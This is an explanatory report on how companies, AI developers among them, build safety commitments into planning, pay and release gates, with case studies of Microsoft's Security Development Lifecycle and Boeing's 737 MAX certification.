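# How AI companies build safety commitments into planning and product decisions

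## How companies plan, and why safety work loses out

A safety commitment is a company's stated promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Developers of advanced AI have made many, including promises to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, to set aside computing power for safety research, and in some cases to stop development if their safeguards fall behind. Several developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have gathered these promises into a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires.

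A company can make a public and sincere safety promise without changing its everyday work. A binding requirement is a commitment that changes what happens by default and that the people it constrains cannot waive alone. Whether a promise becomes binding depends a good deal on whether it is part of how the company allocates its people, machines and time.

### The planning cycle

Large technology companies usually plan both yearly and quarterly. Each year, leaders set the main aims, the budget and the number of people each division may hire. Each quarter, teams turn those aims into their own targets. Google uses a version of this system that one of its early investors brought over from the chipmaker Intel. According to Google's *Set goals with OKRs* (short for "objectives and key results"), the company often sets three to five objectives, with about three measurable results for each. It grades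 them from 0 to 1.0 and reviews the grades at company-wide meetings every quarter. A team's goals need not mirror every company objective, but they should connect to at least one. A safety commitment can be one of these company objectives. If it is not, a team that wants to spend a quarter on safety has to argue that the work serves some other aim, such as growth or reputation.

The priority a safety commitment gets depends largely on how the company labels the goal. *Google's OKR Playbook*, internal guidance reprinted by What Matters, defines a "committed" goal as one for which the company will adjust schedules and reassign staff. The expected grade is 1.0, a team that cannot promise delivery must escalate promptly, and a miss requires a review of what went wrong. An "aspirational" goal has an expected grade of 0.7, and managers should not count on getting all the resources they request.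 A promise to finish dangerous-capability tests before a launch is therefore much weaker if the company labels it aspirational rather than committed. When a project needs several groups, each must list its part among its own goals. This matters for safety work because the people who find a flaw often cannot fix it themselves.

Other parts of the same guidance put safety work at a disadvantage, presumably unintentionally. Every goal must have clear business value, and What Matters tells teams to rewrite any goal they could fully meet without directly benefiting users or the company's finances. Preventing an accident is hard to count as a direct benefit. Results should describe outcomes, and the word "analyze" is treated as a warning sign, although analysis is most of what a safety tester does. Managers assume that a team that meets all its goals without needing all its people is hoarding staff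 or not trying hard enough, and they see this as a reason to move staff elsewhere. A safety team that kept some capacity free for emergencies would therefore look overstaffed.

An AI developer's scarcest resource is often compute, the computing power that research, products and safety testing all share. OpenAI writes in *Building abundant intelligence* that demand across its products helps it decide where to add capacity. Companies can measure customer demand every day, but safety research has no customers, so it can lose out on compute even if no one intends it. A company can build a safety commitment into its compute plan by reserving a fixed share for safety work, as OpenAI pledged to do with 20% in 2023, or by giving that work first claim on machines in the weeks before a release.

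The next stage is the launch review. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of engineers who audit new products against a checklist and sign off on the ones they judge safe, meaning that the service will not fail under the load of its users. The reviewers belong to the company's reliability organisation, and their incentives put reliability ahead of other concerns. They are also under pressure to work quickly, because Google makes up to 70 launches a week and has found that engineers sidestep any process they consider too burdensome, especially near a deadline. At one point, adding a question to the checklist required a vice president's approval. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, reported that Google later turned the checklist into an automated self-service tool. A safety commitment can be an item on such a checklist or a separate sign-off, but either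 way it faces the same pressure to add little work.

Some release rules rely on data and leave less to a reviewer's judgment. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out one for an imaginary Google game service. A service with a reliability target of 99.9% has an "error budget" of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in every million requests over four weeks. Once failures exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. An AI developer could write a similar rule for a dangerous-capability test.

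Performance ratings and pay come last in the cycle, though employees may well think of them first. Google formally separates its goal grades from performance evaluation but acknowledges that the grades can show what someone contributed. Ratings affect bonuses and promotions, and many technology workers also own shares, so they gain when the company's valuation rises. A company can make safety a criterion in ratings or a condition of an executive's bonus, as companies outside AI already do. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that safety clauses in chief executives' pay contracts were more common at firms followed by more stock analysts.

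### Why product goals win

Companies can put a safety commitment in many places, but product goals still tend to prevail. There are several explanations for this, and some imply more blame than others.

The most exact of them concerns pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among tasks that the employer can measure with varying precision. Take the case of two tasks, product work t₁ and safety work t₂. The wage is β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where β is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the employer's imperfect measurements of the two efforts, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each. If the errors in measurement are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the job is worth this much to the employee:

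β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

C is the personal cost of effort and r is the employee's dislike of risk. Since the cost depends only on total effort, the employee spends the next hour on whichever task pays the higher rate. If safety is nearly impossible to measure, σ₂² is very large and pay for safety depends mostly on luck. The risk term then outweighs any benefit, so the employer does best to set α₂ close to zero. But if α₂ is zero, any positive α₁ shifts effort from safety to product. The employer may therefore do better to pay a flat salary with no bonus, even though product output is easy to measure, provided that people will do a decent amount of work for a flat salary.

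In the model, an employer that cannot reward the neglected task has two remedies. It can restrict the competing task, because constraints substitute for pay. It can also split the work into separate jobs, with strong incentives for the person whose output is measurable and weak ones for the other.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about pay. For example, franchise holders face steep incentives, while the managers of identical company-owned stores have none. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) offers evidence closer to safety. It compares workplace injuries, which US employers must record, across firms that missed, just met or comfortably beat analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were significantly higher at firms that met the forecast or only just beat it. The gap was roughly 12%, according to a university summary by Magelssen (2017). It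 coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, and it was wider where unions were weaker and where a firm's insurance premiums responded less to injury claims. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory's prediction that managers who are short of a measured target will make up part of the difference at the expense of something the target leaves out.

By contrast, Bradley and colleagues found that firms covered by more analysts have fewer injuries. In the published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, the association is stronger where a firm's internal governance is weak, and managers at heavily covered firms are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two results can both be true, because one concerns what managers do when a particular number is within reach and the other concerns how closely outsiders watch the firm in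 general. Together they suggest that financial scrutiny harms safety when it covers only profit and may help when it also covers the injury record. No such record exists for the rare and severe accidents that worry AI developers.

Safety can also erode without anyone choosing product over it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space bounded by three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe operation. Management pushes staff away from economic failure and staff avoid overwork, so both pressures move work toward the safety limit. Small daily variations in how staff do their jobs give them many chances to find cheaper and easier methods. Layers of protection make this drift harder to see, because when one layer fails and the others hold, nothing visible happens and no one learns that the safety margin has shrunk.

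Rasmussen drew on court reports from several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. His fullest illustration is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. Separate people had made decisions about the ship's stability, the design of the berths, the passenger numbers and the timetable. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see the combined effect of the decisions. Rasmussen's evidence is limited because it starts from accidents and leaves out firms that drifted for decades without one. It shows how drift leads to disaster, but not how often. He was also sceptical of safety campaigns, a popular remedy, because they counteract the pressures behind drift only for as long as someone keeps them going. He put more hope in showing people where the limits of safe operation are and letting them practise near those limits.

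The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying how an organisation can become unsafe while following its own rules. She examined the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets. A presidential commission blamed managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she began with the same view and gave it up when she read NASA's procedures. In 1985, after one flight had bad O-ring damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager then waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger. The constraint existed to force an extra review, and each waiver was a signed document showing that the review had taken place, but the commission mistook the waivers for recklessness.

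Vaughan found a repeating sequence in the record. Engineers saw damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that judgment became a precedent for accepting somewhat more damage the next time. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves drawn up the earlier charts that showed the risk as acceptable. Review did not break the sequence, because thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. Cost also had a subtle effect. One manager told her that "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings", and that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes because a lost booster was expensive.

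This is one case, but Vaughan studied it in unusual depth, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls the work prescient because of the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam broke off during launch and struck its wing. NASA had seen foam come loose on earlier flights.

Safety commitments can also fail because of what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when someone makes it but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. A company that promises to pause a release under certain conditions immediately gains goodwill, recruits, and perhaps a regulator's patience. It has to give something up only later, if those conditions arise. By then it already has the gains, so it compares only what it would lose by keeping the promise,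 K, with what it would lose by breaking it, L. If K is greater than L, the company breaks the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

Google's guidance on error budgets is a small example of a company softening its own rule. The rule is that a service that has used up its budget stops releasing. Google (2018) calculated that a single bad day could then halt a service's releases for a month, and conceded, "In practice, this may not be acceptable." It recommended at least a drastic slowdown in releases instead. That may well be the better policy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a promise because it learned something or because it became unwilling to keep it. One way to tell is to check whether the company set the terms for revising the promise before the promise became hard to keep.

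Competition raises K. Suppose that two developers could each delay a model by two months for safety tests. Both would prefer a joint delay to no delay, but a developer that delays alone loses customers to the other, so neither delays. Rasmussen thought that a competitive environment turns decision makers toward short-term financial and survival criteria. In his shipping example, competition in the depressed market of the 1980s also neutralised the insurers and national administrations that were supposed to act as a check on shipowners. However, competition rewards the careful firm if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and care about the difference. The problem is greatest where buyers cannot tell, or where the harm would fall on someone else.

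### What growth changes

Growth probably strengthens time inconsistency most directly. Delaying a product by a month forgoes about $1m if the product earns $12m a year, and about $1bn if it earns $12bn. The wording of the promise stays the same as the company grows, so unless someone has arranged for the penalty for breaking it (L) to grow too, the cost of keeping it (K) overtakes that penalty.

Normalisation of deviance should also increase with size, since a larger organisation has more layers between the engineer who has doubts and the executive who decides, and more past launches to cite as precedent. NASA's experience offers some direct support. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that as the launch rate rose, his people were "getting buried" in procedure and working overtime just to keep the paperwork straight. Drift is also more likely when more departments each hold a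 partial view. Size has a mixed effect on measurement. The head of a twenty-person firm can see who does careful work, while the head of a division of two thousand relies on grades and dashboards, but the large firm can also afford a separate safety team to help correct for this. Competitive pressure depends more on rivals than on size, although a company that lists its shares then has analysts' forecasts to meet.

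All this is inference from how the mechanisms work. None of these studies followed a company as it grew and measured its safety at each stage.

OpenAI takes the opposite view of growth, writing in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that it "funds continued investment in research, infrastructure, and safety." Growth does make that money available, and a company without revenue cannot keep a safety team for long. But companies decide whether safety gets any of the money during the planning cycle, when safety competes with products that have just become more valuable.

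### A worked example

Suppose a product team has four engineer-months to spare. Using them on safety would cut the yearly chance of a $200m accident from 10% to 4%, an expected saving of (0.10 − 0.04) × $200m, or $12m. Using them on a new feature would add $5m. The company should therefore prefer the safety work, which is worth $7m more.

A team rated on quarterly revenue will build a new feature rather than do safety work. Suppose the risk of an accident is 10% a year, or about 2.6% a quarter (1 − 0.9^¼). About 97% of quarters will then pass without an accident even if nobody does the safety work, and doing it raises that to 99%. So in nearly every quarter, a team that does the safety work instead of building the feature has less to show for its time. The safety work would make a visible difference about once in sixteen years, and few managers stay in their jobs that long.

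Experience wouldn't settle the matter either. Over ten years, a team that skipped the work has a 35% chance of a clean record (0.9¹⁰), compared with 66% for a team that did it (0.96¹⁰). A clean decade is therefore weak evidence that the work was done, and even weaker evidence that it was unnecessary. People inside the company may still treat it as strong evidence, as NASA's engineers did with each shuttle that came back.

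The safety work is worth more than the $5m feature if it reduces the risk of the $200m accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the engineers' estimate of six could be more than twice too high without changing the answer. The assumption that the company pays for the whole accident matters more. If customers or the public bear most of the loss and the company's share is below about $83m, its expected saving falls below $5m, and the feature becomes the better financial choice for the company as a whole, as well as for the team. Better internal incentives can get a team to act in the company's interest, but they don't make the company account for losses to others. That takes liability, regulation, or directors with duties beyond profit.

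### Ways of making a commitment bind

A gate is a point in development that work may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body has approved it. In the example, a gate would stop the team from shipping its feature until it had done the safety work, so the team would gain nothing by skipping that work. The usual way around a gate is a waiver, which lets work proceed even though it fails a requirement.

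Reserved resources are staff, money or compute that a company sets aside for safety and other teams may not use. With a reserve, the four engineer-months would never have been available to the product team. A reserve lasts only as long as somebody defends it, because it looks like idle capacity to outsiders.

Pay incentives tie part of someone's salary, bonus or shares to safety. They are easy to introduce but hard to get right, because a company can base pay only on what it can measure. For instance, a bonus for having few reported incidents rewards people for not reporting incidents.

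In board oversight, directors supervise management, often through a committee with its own powers and sources of information. Directors do not have quarterly product targets, and in the United States they owe a legal duty of oversight. Their weakness is that they depend on what management tells them, much as the top level of NASA's review depended on its two pages.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This protects a board that gives up profit for safety, but it does not require the board to favour safety. Only shareholders with a minimum stake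 can sue over the balance, so the public that the company is meant to benefit cannot enforce it.

Each of these arrangements can be strong or hollow depending on its details, and five questions bring out the details that matter most.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a named person or body, preferably one whose own targets do not depend on the outcome.
2. What triggers the requirement? A date, a test score or a measured threshold leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "significant risk".
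3. What happens if nobody acts? Work may stop until someone approves it, or continue until someone objects.
4. Who may waive the requirement? If the people it constrains can waive it alone, it is not binding.
5. Who learns of a waiver? The circle may be the team, the whole staff, the board, a regulator or the public.

NASA's launch constraint had a good trigger, damage of a recognised seriousness, but a poor waiver rule, because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it. Its default was to fly after an extra review. Thurgood's error budget policy is stricter because its trigger is a number and its default is to stop releases. During a halt, the team may keep building features if the fault lay elsewhere, such as in a company-wide network failure, but it may not release them. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the figures or what follows from them. The policy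 is uneven on visibility. A team that has repeated outages of one kind must put the repair in its quarterly plan, which colleagues across Google can read, but the policy does not provide for telling anyone when the chief technology officer rules in favour of shipping.

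## Microsoft: security review as a condition of shipping

Since about 2003, Microsoft has required a security review before it ships major software. Few technology companies have kept such a requirement for so long or published so much about how it works. The reviews probably made Microsoft's products safer, but the company's worst recent failures involved decisions that a review before shipping was poorly suited to catch.

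### The 2002 memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed every full-time employee to declare "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." His reasons were largely commercial, since customers would not adopt .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, unless they trusted it. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* printed the memo in full with critical commentary, noting that Microsoft had needed years of public embarrassment to stop its Outlook email program from launching malicious files automatically.

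Gates named nobody to settle these choices and set no penalty for getting them wrong. His instruction became credible because Microsoft stopped work. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide based on a New York Times report, describes 7,000 programmers halting development for February 2002 to take security training. The "security push" on Windows eventually involved more than 8,000 developers, program managers and testers, according to ACSAC's *Distinguished Practitioner*, a profile of Steve Lipner, who helped lead the push.

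A halt of this kind is too expensive to repeat for every product. Lipner and Howard (2005) wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the pushes disrupted schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. Microsoft therefore made the same work a routine part of product development from start to finish.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

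The result was the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL. By 2005 Microsoft was making it mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Stand-alone games for young children were exempt. Michael Howard, Lipner's co-author, told eWEEK that the rule covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

Engineers on those products had to take security training every year. At the start of a project, the product team asked a central security team for an adviser, known as a "security buddy", who stayed with the project until release. During design, the product team did threat modelling. For each component, it listed what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and how likely harm was, and then chose countermeasures. The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable step, although bug counts understated its value because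 it prevented many flaws from being written. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, much of the best security work was the hardest for managers to measure.

While writing the code, the team used tools to scan it for common mistakes and ran "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. People also read the code, because the scanners missed some errors. Once the product was complete enough for outside users to try, the team held a security push of its own, which also covered code carried over from previous versions.

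The last step was the Final Security Review, in which the central security team, rather than the people who wanted to ship the product, judged whether it was ready. Lipner and Howard describe a questionnaire, an interview and, for major releases, penetration testing, in which testers attack the product as an intruder would. Reviewers also rechecked bugs that the product team had first labelled as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings through reclassification. If testers found many flaws, the product team was supposed to return to the earlier stage that should have caught them, because fixing only those flaws would leave others in place.

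The effectiveness of a gate like this depends on its rules for exceptions, which Microsoft's *Phase 5*, part of the 2012 edition of the SDL, sets out. A team that could not meet a requirement had to ask its security adviser for an exception, and the adviser could grant one if the overall risk was tolerable. The team then had to log the problem and correct it in the next release. If the adviser refused and the two sides could not agree on a compromise, the product could not ship unless the team met the requirement or appealed to higher management.

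An appeal was typically based on what Microsoft called a "business justification". The adviser and the team wrote a joint report on the risk, which normally went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to have passed failed the review immediately, and its own executives and the security executive were told.

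Microsoft's rule was stronger than NASA's launch constraint because the default was to stop and someone outside the product team made the first decision. At NASA, the booster manager could waive the constraint himself. But Microsoft's published procedure did not specify whose decision would stand if the executives disagreed, and it had no step for telling the board or customers about an exception.

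### Did it reduce vulnerabilities?

Lipner and Howard found that Microsoft issued fewer security bulletins in the first year after releasing Windows Server 2003, which had gone through most of the SDL, than in the first year after releasing Windows 2000, which predated it. They also found fewer bulletins for a database product and an email server after updates that followed a security push, comparing equal periods before and after each update. The web server in Windows Server 2003 had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was not installed by default. Later, Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* credited the SDL with helping to bring critical vulnerabilities in 2011 to their lowest level in five years.

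Lipner and Howard thought it premature to make conclusive claims, and the evidence does have weaknesses. They worked on the programme they were evaluating. The comparisons had small numbers and no control group, so other changes between versions could explain part of the fall. Bulletins also record flaws that somebody found and reported, so the count depends on how hard outsiders looked. Still, several products improved at once, and it seems more likely than not that the SDL caused a good share of the improvement.

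A bigger limitation is that all these figures describe software that Microsoft shipped to customers. As its business moved to the cloud, customers came to depend just as much on how Microsoft ran its own systems, and a fall in bulletins shows almost nothing about that.

### How the gate came to cover less

Microsoft adapted the SDL to faster releases through changes that were each reasonable on their own. The 2012 rules applied current requirements to the new features in an update, but not retroactively to the rest of the product. A version for teams that worked in short cycles went further. Microsoft's *Appendix T* includes the guiding principle that security work should not take so much time that it significantly affects a team's "feature velocity". It therefore does not require a work cycle devoted to security, although Gates had told staff ten years earlier to choose security over features.

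The review also moved closer to the release date. Lipner and Howard had placed it two to six months before the software was finished, while the recommended time in the 2012 rules was four to six weeks before release. A later review leaves less time to send a team back to an earlier stage. The change doesn't prove that reviews got worse, though, because better tools might have made them quicker.

The focus on what is new continued in online services. Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview* states that new features and material changes undergo the final review. An unchanged system does not trigger one, even if attackers have become far more capable since Microsoft built it.

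### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

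The hackers had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key replacement in its login system for business customers, but staff replaced keys in the consumer system by hand. After a major cloud outage linked to that manual process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether, and no alarm warned staff about old keys.

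A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But some customers had asked for a single place to look up the keys for both systems, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that distinguished the two kinds of key. As a result, the stolen key could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence that the key had been in the file it blamed. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. When the board's review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the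 key.

The Board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It also interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, had rebuilt its login system after a 2009 attack suspected to be the work of the same group. An investigation that starts from a disaster can make ordinary decisions look reckless, but the comparison with other providers makes it harder to argue that Microsoft had merely been unlucky.

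### Decisions that never reached the gate

In a second case, an employee reported a flaw in a Microsoft product that lets staff log in once and then use many programs. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, said he had found the flaw in 2016, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica published his account in June 2024. An intruder who had already broken into an organisation's own servers could exploit the flaw to impersonate employees and reach their files in the cloud, leaving little trace.

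Harris pressed for a fix for years. He said the team that handled vulnerability reports replied that the attack did not cross a "security boundary", because the intruder needed access to a server first. He also said a product leader told him that acknowledging the flaw could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning the US government's cloud business. Russian hackers later used the technique in the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020. Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the issue had been reviewed multiple times and matched the industry consensus.

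Harris's recollection of the commercial motive is one person's testimony. Even without it, the argument about boundaries shows how a definition can keep a problem out of a process. The product had already shipped, so no release was waiting for approval, and a flaw outside the definition did not trigger an urgent repair.

The signing key is a similar case. Microsoft made an operating decision to stop replacing keys, and it left the automation unfinished without really deciding to. Neither produced a release for a security adviser to block. Inaction kept a product from shipping under the SDL, but it left an old key working. The key lookup service is the exception, because the flaw came from a software change of the kind a final review exists to examine. Either the review missed the flaw or the change was never properly reviewed, so the gate may well have failed there. The Board found that without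 that flaw, the hackers could not have reached the government departments' email. The harm therefore required both the gate's narrow coverage and a probable failure within it.

### The repair

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken into its corporate email. The Cyber Safety Review Board then advised Microsoft to consider giving feature development lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements, so that the two would not compete for resources.

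In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote to all staff that if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, they should "do security". He added that this could mean delaying new features or ending support for older systems. The instruction was similar to Gates's, but Microsoft did more to support it. Every employee now has a security priority that counts in performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. A commentator on the technology site Thurrott.com objected in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* that the company had not halted development of its main software platforms, as it had in 2002.

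Microsoft also tied executive pay to security, though only a small part of it. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' annual bonuses. According to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, a German report on the company's pay filing for fiscal 2025, financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus and an assessment of operational performance determined the other 30%. If the one-third rule applied to that 30%, security would have determined about 10% of his target bonus of roughly $7.5m, or $0.75m. That would be less than 1% of his total pay that year, which was $96.5m, including $84.2m in shares. Other executives' bonuses were split equally between the two measures, so security would have determined about 17% of their target bonuses. The following year Nadella's total pay fell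 to $90.6m, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributed to weaker revenue from the Xbox games business.

The changes to how Microsoft runs its systems may matter more. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's July progress update, describes deputy security chiefs and a central register of risks, which can give a problem an owner even when no product is about to ship. It also reports that engineering defaults now stop 83% of the company's software-building pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources. These defaults apply every day, without waiting for a review. Microsoft concludes that security foundations last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited", which is a fair criticism of relying on a review at the end of development.

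Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* also recommends that each security exception have an expiry date, a plan for compliance and approval from a level of management that depends on the severity of the risk. Teams must justify an exception again when it expires, which makes it less likely to be forgotten and last as long as the 2016 key did.

According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft sets these objectives and grades itself on them. Most of the published figures count protections in place, such as the 99.97% of user and device pairs that have phishing-resistant login checks. These figures are useful evidence of work done, but they don't show how many attacks now fail.

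In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, more than a year after Nadella's memo, but the fix was incomplete and attackers found a way around it. The breach was a test of the security review requirement, because a security fix is itself a release and so was subject to it.

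## Boeing: production targets and a board without a safety committee

Microsoft imposed its security review on itself, and its executives could overrule it. Boeing needs outside approval, because US airlines may not carry passengers on a new aircraft model until the national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has certified it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both times, flight software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

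### Matching Airbus

In 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, announced the fuel-efficient A320neo, and Boeing's customers began to consider it. Boeing could design a new aircraft, which might take ten years, or fit larger engines to the existing 737, which would take six. The board chose the new engines in August 2011. Shareholders later sued the directors, and Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) summarised their complaint in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. It alleged that the directors asked about engine options, schedules and customer contracts, but not about how the larger engines would affect safety. It also alleged that they let the chief executive settle the final design without returning to the board.

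The Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the most detailed account of what followed, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. They found that senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and that the head of the programme called the clock an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the first flight in 2016, it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

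Any large project has deadlines and rewards people for meeting them, so none of this is damning in itself. A second goal did more harm because it gave staff a reason to play down what was new about the aircraft.

### Avoiding the simulator

An airline saves money if pilots who already fly one version of the 737 can learn the next on a tablet computer instead of in a flight simulator. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011 it signed a contract promising Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200m and almost $400m.

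The larger engines tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The FAA might have asked for more training if it saw MCAS as an unfamiliar flight-control function. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact", and staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal to check the measured airspeed against a computed one, partly because it might have required simulator training.

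In March 2016 two programme leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The Southwest contract made the more cautious decision on training expensive before Boeing had developed even the initial concepts for MCAS. By 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes and the grounding at $20bn, excluding litigation, or about fifty times the most that the Southwest clause could have cost. As in the example of the product team with four spare engineer-months, people harmed their own company by pursuing an immediate target.

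### Warnings that stayed inside

In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the investigators found no evidence that the company had told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share those documents.

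Other staff asked the right questions about MCAS, including one who asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set it off and another who asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues did not treat either question as a reason to change the design. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He signed off on key design decisions but supervised none of the engineers whose advice he relied on.

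FAA certification was legally an external check that could have caught these problems, but the FAA delegates much of the checking to "authorized representatives", who are Boeing employees with permission to act for the agency. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

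Boeing also continued to raise output despite warnings from the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". According to Pierson's later testimony, he told the manager that the military would halt production over such problems, and the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

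The House report is limited because one party's staff wrote it, working backward from two disasters. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline, also made mistakes. The crew of the previous day's flight had recovered from the same fault, but their captain left the step that saved them out of the maintenance log. But the report quotes documents written years before the crashes, so hindsight could not have influenced what they say. They show Boeing drifting towards the limit of safe operation, in the way Rasmussen described, through a series of choices that each saved time or money.

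### The directors' duty of oversight

Courts rarely hold directors liable for business decisions that turn out badly. Under Delaware law, which governs Boeing's board, directors can be liable for failing to supervise the company, but the rule, from the 1996 *Caremark* case, is narrow. Shareholders must show that directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough.

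The board's duty is therefore to have a reporting system and heed it. A board that considers honest reports in good faith has complied even if a disaster follows. Courts routinely reject the argument that controls must have been deficient because something went wrong. The judge in *Caremark* called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. To take over that decision, shareholders must allege specific facts showing that the board can't judge the matter impartially, for instance because most of its members probably face liability themselves.

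In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made directors' duty of oversight more demanding for risks that are "mission critical" to a business. The case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three customers. The board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it. The court held that leaving food safety to management's discretion was not a good-faith effort to oversee it.

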